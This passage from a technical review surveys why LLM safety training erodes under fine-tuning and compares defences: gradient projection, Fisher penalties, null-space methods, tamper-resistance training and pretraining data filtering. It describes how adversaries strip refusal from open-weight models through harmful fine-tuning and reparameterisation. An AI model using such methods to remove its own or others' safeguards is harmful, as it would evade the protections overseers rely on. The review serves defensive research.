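Other researchers trace the weakness to how answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tested models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore greatly reduce harmful answers by changing only the first few tokens.

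*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem that explains why safety training might mainly change the opening of an answer. Once a model has seen enough of an answer, it already continues in the same way, so later tokens contribute only small gradients. Training therefore leaves the model's later predictions close to those of the base model.

If refusal depends on the opening, protecting the opening should preserve it. The researchers behind *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* used a training objective that weakens a token's gradient as its probability rises above the original model's, with the strongest restraint on the first five tokens. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with an ASR of 1.5%:

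| Task | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, openings protected | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, openings protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The restraint also kept the attack success rate at 4.6% after deliberate training on harmful answers, compared with 88.9% without it. Most of the damage to Llama-2 therefore seems to come from the gradients of the first few tokens. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT lost almost no safety on the same three tasks even with ordinary training, which is another reason to doubt that the loss is inevitable.

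The evidence about the first few tokens is compatible with the weights having sensitive directions. Gradients from those tokens could point along these directions from the start of fine-tuning, or they could move the weights along a path that later curves into them.

Safety classifiers, which label requests or answers, are vulnerable too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* found that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the refusal rate of the classifier Granite Guardian from 85% to 0%. All of its outputs became ambiguous, so it may have lost the ability to give any clear verdict, not just the ability to recognise harmful content.

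### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could move a safety-trained model in a straight line along the first fine-tuning gradient, then compare the result with fine-tuning the same model normally over a path of equal length. The straight path should do much less damage if curvature drift is the main cause, but refusal should already weaken along it if conflicting gradients are responsible.

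Measuring the KL divergence on harmful prompts at many points along each route would show how fast the damage grows. The damage should grow at first with the square of the distance if there is a conflict in the first gradient. The fourth-power law applies only when that conflict is close to zero. The measurements would have to start at very short distances, where these approximations are most reliable.

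The same set-up could test the other explanations. Repeating it with gradients from only the first five tokens, and then from only the later ones, would show how much of the damage comes from training on the opening tokens. Training at several learning rates and comparing models whose weights had moved equally far would show whether lower rates change the direction in which the weights move or only reduce how far they move.

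## Protecting sensitive directions during fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a chat model want it to keep refusing dangerous requests. If they knew which directions in weight space refusal depends on, they could penalise movement along those directions or remove it from each update. They could also train the model beforehand so that the same movement weakens refusal less. Several such methods preserve safety well in their developers' tests, but replaying a few hundred old safety examples can work as well without measuring curvature.

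### Penalties weighted by the Fisher matrix

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new tasks without losing old ones. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θ* are the weights of the safety-trained model, Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the safety Fisher matrix and λ sets the strength. This is the quadratic rule with every off-diagonal entry set to zero. Each training step needs only a little extra arithmetic per weight, but the developer has to store Fᵢ and θᵢ*. For full fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model, that means 16 gigabytes for each at two bytes per number. Estimating Fᵢ also takes time. *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this overhead as large and instead measures importance by how much the weights changed in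 earlier training.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared EWC with other methods from continual learning. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless prompts with helpful answers, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by the task score:

| Method | School mathematics | Programming |
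|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8% | 46.4%, 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8% | 8.7%, 8.5% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9%, 22.6% | 0.4%, 20.7% |
| Replay of stored outputs (DER) | 0.5%, 22.0% | 0.5%, 18.9% |

DER keeps 250 to 500 safety examples and penalises changes in the model's token scores on them. EWC protected refusal poorly during fine-tuning on mathematics and lost more than half of the programming score.

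The missing off-diagonal entries could explain both problems. Suppose refusal has one stiff direction, with curvature 100, spread evenly over a million weights. Each diagonal entry is then 0.0001, so the penalty is almost flat in every direction in those weights. Raising λ a millionfold would restore the protection, but it would also block 999,999 directions that don't affect refusal.

Other methods apply the penalty more selectively. *AlignGuard-LoRA* applies a Fisher-weighted penalty only to the part of a LoRA update that it classes as critical to alignment, and a separate stability penalty to the rest. Its reasoning is inconsistent because it places safety in low-curvature regions but penalises movement along high-curvature directions. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* penalises changes in activations within a safety subspace, giving each direction its own weight and updating these weights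 every 50 steps. It calls the weights Fisher information but estimates them from the average squared activation along each direction, which measures how large the activations are rather than how much the output depends on them.

### Removing part of each update

Projection can protect a direction that mixes many weights. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu keep the eigenvectors that hold 90% of the safety Fisher matrix's total curvature, about eight per LoRA layer. With these as the columns of V, they replace each task gradient g with

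g̃ = g − VVᵀg.

On models with seven billion parameters, finding the directions took about 12 minutes per task, and the projection added about 18% to the time per training step. The full method also loosens the projection in layers with little safety curvature, penalises changes in the answers to safety prompts, and retrains briefly on safety examples if refusals drop too far.

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn. The safety score below averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so it doesn't show how much of a gain comes from refusal alone. SafeGrad is a projection method that recomputes its direction at every step.

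| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor, strict projection only | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| SafeAnchor, complete | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Projection accounts for most of the gain, but loosening it raised the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4 and also raised the task score. This is hard to explain if safety depends on the blocked directions, since the looser projection allows more movement along them.

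### When the sensitive direction rotates

An example with two weights shows how a projection can become outdated. Refusal has curvature 100 along s = (1, 0) and none along (0, 1), and the proposed update is (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. Projection sets the first entry to zero, leaving (0, 0.08).

Now let s rotate by 10 degrees, to (0.985, 0.174), while the projection stays the same. The update (0, 0.08) has a component of 0.08 × 0.174 = 0.014 along the new direction, so about 17% of the projected step leaks through. The quadratic rule gives the effect on refusal:

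| Update | Movement along the sensitive direction | Change in the output distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before rotation | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Projected, before rotation | 0 | 0 |
| Projected, after rotation | 0.014 | 0.0096 |
| Ten projected steps, after rotation | 0.139 | 0.96 |

A single leak does little harm, but leaks in the same direction add up. The damage grows with the square of their sum, so ten leaks do about five times as much damage as the original unprotected step.

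Springer and colleagues object to fixed subspaces for this reason. SafeAnchor's complete method recomputes the subspace after each task and merges it with the old one. In tests without this update, the final safety score after three tasks was 80.1 instead of 85.2. Using a stale subspace therefore lowered the score by about five points, far less than the protection had raised it, although the other safety measures may have repaired some of the leakage.

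The optimiser can move the weights along a sensitive direction even without rotation. Suppose the sensitive direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1). If Adam divides the two entries by 1 and 4, the step becomes (1, −0.25), which is no longer perpendicular to (1, 1). Projecting the final update instead of the gradient would avoid this.

Recomputing the direction more often reduces staleness but costs more. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) rebuilds its subspace after a fixed number of steps, in a method that protects general abilities during safety training. SafeGrad, the method in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), computes a new safety gradient g_s at every step. If g·g_s is negative, the task update would increase the safety loss, so SafeGrad replaces g with

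g′ = g − (g·g_s / |g_s|²)g_s

and then adds a multiple of g_s. The second gradient roughly doubles the computation. A-GEM uses the same projection without the addition.

A-GEM's projection ensures only to first order that the safety loss doesn't rise, although Alssum and colleagues describe this as a formal guarantee. It also protects only one direction at a time. Near the safety-trained weights θ*, the safety gradient g_s is roughly F(θ − θ*), so it mainly reflects how the weights have already moved. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, A-GEM's attack success rate on the mathematics task rose from 0.9% to 16.6%, while DER's rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%.

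### Leaving harmful prompts' activations unchanged

Some projection methods use activations instead of gradients. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, add a fixed module, computed from safety data, which keeps the adapter's output away from existing safety features. GuardSpace, the method that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, works on the input side. Let the columns of X be a weight matrix's inputs on harmful prompts. The method finds the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero, puts them in the columns of Q, and replaces the LoRA update BA with

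ΔW = BAP, where P = QQᵀ.

Since PX = 0, the update doesn't change the matrix's output on those prompts. If this holds for every changed matrix, the next layer's inputs don't change either. The protection then works on those prompts for updates of any size and remains valid as the weights change, which is an advantage over gradient projection.

However, the guarantee needs an exact null space, which may not exist. If 520 prompts have 20 tokens each, X has 10,400 columns in a space of perhaps 4,096 dimensions, so the columns may span the whole space. Researchers therefore have to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection approximate. The protection also has to generalise to new prompts. With 120 prompts, the share of harmful answers was 24.8%, but with more than about 220 it fell to between 4% and 6%.

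Most of the protection came from the projector. After training on mathematics with 10% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 3.6% of test prompts with the full method and 52.0% without the projector. Zhang and colleagues also start the adapter from the parts of the weights least relevant to safety, but removing that step raised the figure only to 5.2%. The attack success rate stayed near its starting level for eight passes over the data with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it. The harmful training examples probably resemble the protected prompts, so the projector may also prevent the model from learning from those examples.

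### Safe LoRA and the opposite projection

*Safe LoRA* (2024) needs no safety data and no further training. It takes the difference V between the weights of the safety-trained model and its base model, and after fine-tuning it computes

P = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If the cosine similarity between an update ΔW and PΔW is below a threshold, it replaces ΔW with PΔW. This keeps movement along the alignment directions, whereas SafeAnchor removes movement along the sensitive ones. The two recipes can both make sense, because the directions that changed most in safety training need not be the stiffest.

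P is not a true projection, though, because it depends on V's size as well as its directions. Doubling V doubles P. Suppose V has length 2 and 100 equal singular values. Each squared singular value is then 0.04, and dividing by V's length gives 0.02, so P shrinks even the movement it is meant to preserve, leaving only 2% of its length. Safe LoRA might therefore restore safety partly by undoing the fine-tuning.

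The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers followed by accuracy in mathematics, after training on data with 10% harmful examples:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4%, 13.8% | 4.8%, 49.0% | 2.0%, 77.2% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0%, 23.8% | 30.0%, 66.4% | 50.0%, 69.8% |
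| Safe LoRA | 36.0%, 23.6% | 10.4%, 50.4% | 6.0%, 77.0% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6%, 28.0% | 3.2%, 65.4% | 2.8%, 70.2% |

Safe LoRA returned the accuracy of Qwen and Gemma almost to its level before fine-tuning. Llama kept what it had learned but remained unsafe. On clean data, Llama's two scores were identical with and without Safe LoRA, which suggests that the threshold left every update unchanged.

Safe LoRA's threshold matters, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) tunes it between 0.1 and 1.0 when using the method as a baseline. *CSULoRA* (2026) avoids the all-or-nothing choice by gradually shrinking the parts of an update that lie outside the alignment subspace.

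### Can safety be separated from useful learning?

Ponkshe and colleagues found no safety subspace separate from those that useful training relies on. But they compared only the output sides of the updates, while GuardSpace separates updates by their inputs.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in reverse, to protect general abilities during safety training (*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*). They collected activations on 1,000 ordinary examples and projected each safety gradient onto the directions in which those activations were close to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 82%. The projection increased the time per training step by 5% to 8%.

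Safety and general abilities depend on weight directions that are different but partly overlap. If the directions were exactly the same, this training would have had almost nothing left to change. The overlap showed when Niu and colleagues used more ordinary examples to build the projection, which preserved general abilities better but made the model less safe.

Wei and colleagues had earlier found that freezing individual weights failed to protect refusal. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tried freezing in rotated coordinates. They multiply each weight matrix by the eigenvectors of its input activations on safety examples, then freeze the entries with the largest safety gradients. Freezing 10% of the entries in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B gave an average attack success rate of 14.7% in the rotated coordinates and 34.0% in the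 original ones.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the advantage was much smaller, at 6.9% against 9.2%, and accuracy was 1.4 points lower. Freezing only 1% of the rotated entries worked about as well as freezing 10%. This could mean that very few entries matter, but optimisers such as Adam also behave differently in rotated coordinates. Training in those coordinates with nothing frozen would show whether the rotation alone helps.

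The results suggest that safety and useful learning can be separated well enough for some tasks, especially on the input side. They don't show that a few stiff directions make this possible, since a null space can leave thousands of directions free and protect thousands of others.

### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the usual loss with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

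minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε) over all ε with |ε| ≤ ρ.

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization computes the gradient g, moves temporarily from the weights θ to θ + ρg/|g|, computes a second gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights. The method doesn't require identifying the sensitive directions beforehand, but *Sharpness-Aware Training for Free* (2022) notes that it generally doubles the computation.

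Protection depends on which loss the developer flattens. Guo and colleagues used ASAM, a variant of SAM, while fine-tuning on ordinary data. It protected only partially, and less so with more data. To make refusal itself tolerate larger weight changes, a developer would have to flatten the loss on refusals during safety training.

The radius matters too. Consider two models whose refusal margins fall in a straight line along their most sensitive directions:

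| Model | Starting margin | Fall in margin per unit of distance | Refusal loss at distance 0.1 | Refusal loss at distance 0.5 | Distance to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.91 | 20 | 0.007 | 3.13 | 0.35 |
| B | 4.60 | 5 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

With a radius of 0.1, SAM would favour model A because A is more confident, even though it fails much sooner, but with a radius of 0.5 SAM would favour model B. The radius therefore has to be about as large as the distance later fine-tuning will move the weights along sensitive directions. Enlarging a basin with random noise could leave those directions as sensitive as before.

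The evidence for flatness as a defence is weaker than the evidence for projection. Vaccine, an earlier method, trains a model to stay safe when its activations change slightly. In SafeAnchor's comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vaccine scored higher than ordinary LoRA on safety (58.9 versus 43.6) but lower on the task (58.6 versus 62.7). Mixing in safety data scored higher than Vaccine on both measures.

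### What a fair test would include

Refusals of harmless requests need separate measurement, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. GuardSpace's main results cover only harmful answers and task accuracy. Alssum and colleagues found that a model trained with DER on mathematics and some harmful examples refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't report over-refusal for EWC, A-GEM or Safe LoRA.

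Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, show how much this can change the verdict. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in turn on programming, German summaries and science questions, and compared two ways of replaying the same 500 safety examples. These are Mistral's average results over three task orders:

| Training | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
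|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Replay with written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Replay matching the original model's outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% |

The task scores were similar for all three kinds of fine-tuning, so they would not have revealed the extra refusals. The original Llama-3 had an attack success rate of only 5.8%, but it also refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts. A defence that preserved its behaviour perfectly would preserve this excessive caution too.

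Preserving the refusal direction doesn't replace these measurements. Training Mistral to match its original outputs kept the direction's cosine similarity to the original at 0.976. Replay with written answers kept it at only 0.718, but the resulting model gave far fewer harmful answers. The original Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests, so preserving its internal geometry couldn't make it safe.

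Tests should also be long and varied, since a method that only slows the drift can look successful in a short run. After ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks, Llama-3's ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the task order. SafeAnchor extended its test to five tasks, and its safety score fell to 81.6, compared with 54.3 for SafeGrad and 24.9 for ordinary LoRA. SafeAnchor's score was still falling by about two points per task.

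Comparisons also depend heavily on how researchers tune the competing methods. AsFT, which restricts updates using the alignment direction, scored 26.0% in mathematics in Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, slightly above ordinary LoRA. In Kim and colleagues' test, it scored 19.7%, less than half the score of full fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) calls for judging safety relative to what the model can do. One way is to train every version to the same task score, including one that uses ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. If that version stayed as safe as the versions that protect sensitive directions, there would be little reason to compute those directions.

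## Tamper resistance when the adversary holds the weights

Penalties and projections protect a model only if the person training it uses them. An adversary who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can train it without them. The developer also can't control access or check requests and answers, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, so any protection has to be in the weights before release.

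No change to the weights can stop someone with the money to train a model from scratch. Tamper resistance is therefore measured by how much data, computing power and skill it takes to remove a safeguard. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a language model resists tampering should be equally clear about which attacks it covers.

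An adversary also wants a model that still works. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that unrestrained harmful training cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request and still be of little help. Their main results therefore include only attacks that lower this accuracy by at most a tenth.

### Four ways to make removal harder

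Suppose harmful training has to move the weights a distance d before the model stops refusing. If the gradient has length |g| and the step size is η, each step covers a distance of η|g|, so training takes roughly

N ≈ d / (η|g|)

steps. A developer can try to increase d, reduce |g| or force the adversary to use a smaller η. The remaining option is to accept that refusal will fail and make sure the model has little dangerous knowledge to offer when it does.

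| Change to the model | Intended effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the region where refusal survives | Larger d | A region that is wide in random directions can be narrow in harmful ones |
| Weaken the gradients that harmful training uses | Smaller \|g\| | Larger steps can make up for smaller gradients |
| Raise the curvature | Smaller η | Harmless training slows down too |
| Remove dangerous knowledge | Compliance gains little | Users can supply the knowledge themselves |

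A pretrained model is usually already close to weights that suit a new task, so increasing that distance is hard. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that methods designed to increase it have proved ineffective.

Flattening the loss can even help the adversary, since a flatter loss allows a larger stable step size. If a developer makes the loss on harmful answers ten times flatter in every direction, the gradient shrinks tenfold but the largest stable step size grows tenfold, so training takes as many steps as before. Adam's rescaling makes much of this adjustment automatically.

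### The arithmetic of small steps

Raising the curvature in only some directions slows plain gradient descent. As in the linear models described earlier, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If η is greater than 2/λ, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The stiffest direction therefore limits the step size for all the others, which slows progress along them.

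Suppose the top curvature is 1,000, while the direction that restores harmful answers has a curvature of 1. The step size must stay below 0.002, so each step removes at most 0.2% of the remaining distance along the useful direction. After 500 steps, 37% of the distance still remains. The table gives the figures for other values of the top curvature, with the step size just below its limit:

| Top curvature | Largest stable step size | Steps until 37% remains | Steps until 1% remains |
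|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 50 | 228 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 500 | 2,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 23,000 |

If both curvatures were 1, a single step with η = 1 would reach the minimum. The number of steps depends on the ratio between the curvatures, so reducing both by the same factor doesn't change it.

Rosati and colleagues turned this into a defence called SpecDef. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a huge factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model gives practically the same answers, and in Llama-3.1-8B, scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one point. But further training is stable only with steps too small to have any useful effect.

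The team then tried to retrain a protected model on hazardous biology knowledge that an earlier method had suppressed. With a factor of 10,000, training broke down at all five learning rates they tested, usually within about ten steps, but smaller factors sometimes made training faster. The arithmetic above is only a rough guide to these results, because the team used a version of Adam.

Rewriting a model in different coordinates can change its curvature without changing its answers, so a defence that relies on curvature is weak against an adversary who can choose coordinates where training is fast. Rosati and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad class of such defences, including their own. A skilled adversary can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only linearly with its size. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, the adversary had to make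 it four to ten times as large. At the upper end, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

An adversary can therefore undo the defence with little effort, even though it had completely stopped ordinary training. The team recommends such methods for preventing accidents, but says they cannot guarantee protection against determined adversaries. Even for preventing accidents, SpecDef has a serious drawback, because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

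### Training against simulated attacks

An earlier approach was to train the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. At each step, it simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run, measures how unsafe the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated run will do less damage. A second term in the loss preserves general abilities.

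The choice of loss mattered. When the team trained the defence to raise the adversary's training loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell as usual. When they trained it to make predictions uncertain instead, the defence eventually blocked the simulated attack over its whole length.

For their main experiments, the team suppressed hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons, where guessing gives 25% accuracy.

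| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Four other methods, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3–66.0% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3–47.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3–42.2% |

These were by far the best results at the time, though TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. The gain for refusal was small. After harmful fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was about 62% to 64% with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the conversational ability score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

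Qi and colleagues tested how durable the protection of biological knowledge was by repeating three of the original attacks on a released TAR model. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The published scores lay within the range they found, but for each attack, the most successful of the five runs raised accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

An average over many attacks can hide such failures. If 24 attacks leave the score at 25% and two restore it to 70%, the average is 28.5%, but the adversary needs only one successful attack. A few types of fine-tuning also overcame the defence in Tamirisa and colleagues' own results.

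Qi and colleagues also found that, in the attacks TAR resisted, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the loss jumped. The defence was much weaker when training remained stable, and they suspect that it relied on the instability. Large steps in a region of high curvature would produce the same pattern, so TAR may have worked mainly by raising the curvature. Its designers had wanted it to move the model to a region from which harmful training couldn't recover the knowledge.

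The defence had not removed the hazardous biology knowledge, since accuracy on it largely returned after training on data the defence was not meant to affect. The side effects were also worse than they had appeared in the first tests. The later of two released versions scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

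### Wider stress tests

According to Hossain and colleagues, a review of earlier work found that developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands of harmful training steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them. Their benchmark covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. For most combinations of model and tampering, they tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the most damaging one that preserved the model's abilities. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

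Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without extra defence and 0.76 with TAR, but TAR had reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so larger models don't seem much harder to tamper with.

The team itself also applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level in both chat models. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

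The defences worked better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, a defence tuned against this attack, lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 in the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength harmful training, the tuned defences allowed scores of at least 0.82. A developer might therefore use them to reduce accidents, but they offer little protection against someone who can try several settings.

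Rosati and colleagues measured how long earlier defences delayed the relearning of hazardous biology by counting the steps until accuracy on the biology part of WMDP passed 60%. With TAR, accuracy stayed below that threshold for the full 510 steps at the lowest learning rate. At the other four rates, it passed 60% after 66 to 126 steps, about three to seven times as many as for ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. This is a real increase, but the ordinary model relearns in so few steps that the delay is still short.

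Developers of frontier open-weight models rarely publish results from adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one known case, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% of the first-stage training data. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last stage to keep flagged documents that it labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

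The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the team's other defences could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid a defence added after pretraining, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

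These models had received no training to refuse, so the experiment tests whether removing refusal would be worth the effort, not whether refusal becomes harder to remove. Filtering is therefore useful where harm depends on specialised knowledge, such as how to alter a virus, but it would do much less to prevent a model from writing threats or fraudulent emails, which require little knowledge beyond ordinary language.

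Filtering also can't keep a model from using information in its prompt. Filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood further training together with such a passage.

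Other experiments cast some doubt on the 10,000-step figure. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, a filtered model passed 60% on the biology test after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate, but at the next lower rate it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of the biology test, so they removed many questions that a model could answer by guesswork. The filtered model had already scored 41% on the standard version before the attack, and some of its later gains may have come from learning test-taking shortcuts.

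A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that even 10,000 steps cost only about $200. The 305 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of what the models saw in pretraining. The post says its author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size, so it isn't clear what an adversary would have to spend on a much larger model.

Missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a model that has no information about the harmful task by two measures but learns it in a single gradient step. Rewriting a model in other coordinates changes how fast it learns without changing the information it holds. The construction doesn't contradict the filtering experiments, but it means developers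 have to measure resistance by training the model rather than infer it from what they removed.

### Is concentration the weakness?

If refusal relies on a few directions, whether spreading it over many helps protect it depends on what the developer spreads. In the earlier example, the model's refusal margin starts at 4 and falls by 2 per unit of distance along its steepest direction, so refusal fails at a distance of 2. Spreading the same sensitivity over a hundred times as many weights makes no difference to harmful training, because the gradient is still one vector of length 2, with more nonzero entries, and training can follow it as before.

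Redundancy would help more. Suppose the model had four mechanisms like this one, acting along perpendicular directions, and each could produce a refusal by itself. The adversary would have to defeat all four, and the shortest distance would double to √(4 × 2²) = 4. With a hundred mechanisms, it would be 20. The distance grows only with the square root of the number of mechanisms, and the number of training steps may grow even more slowly, because each step can weaken all of them at once.

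Redundancy should protect better against an adversary who disables a few parts of the model than against one who retrains all of it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds that refusal relies on a small group of attention heads, and tests a defence that randomly switches heads off during safety training so that more of them learn to support refusal. The trained models were more robust and kept their general abilities. In Labunets's small experiment, varied openings had a similar effect, since erasing a single direction then prevented fewer refusals. Neither result shows that making refusal more redundant would slow harmful fine-tuning.

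Another approach is to tie safety to abilities the adversary wants to keep. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced SEAM, which trains a model until the gradients for harmful and useful answers point in opposite directions. Harmful training should then make the model worse at everything else. This seems feasible because Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful training already rely on many of the same directions.

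The tie has to be very tight, though, because even if the two gradients are almost opposite, harmful training can still move the weights along the part of its gradient perpendicular to the useful one. To first order, this movement does not damage useful abilities. The gradients also change as the weights move, so they may not stay opposed.

Tests of such ties have been discouraging. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, and Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) was among the four that made almost no difference in the chat models. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that attacks without fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from at most 2% to 73–96% with SEAM as the defence, and from 4–29% to 26–62% with TAR. Extra training against these attacks reduced their success by only 10% to 20%.

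SEAM makes harmful training degrade a model's useful abilities, but it leaves the model with much of the dangerous knowledge from pretraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to such training is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can draw out that knowledge by changing its prompts or internal representations, which takes much less effort than training. Tying safety to useful abilities therefore deters only an adversary who needs to train the model.
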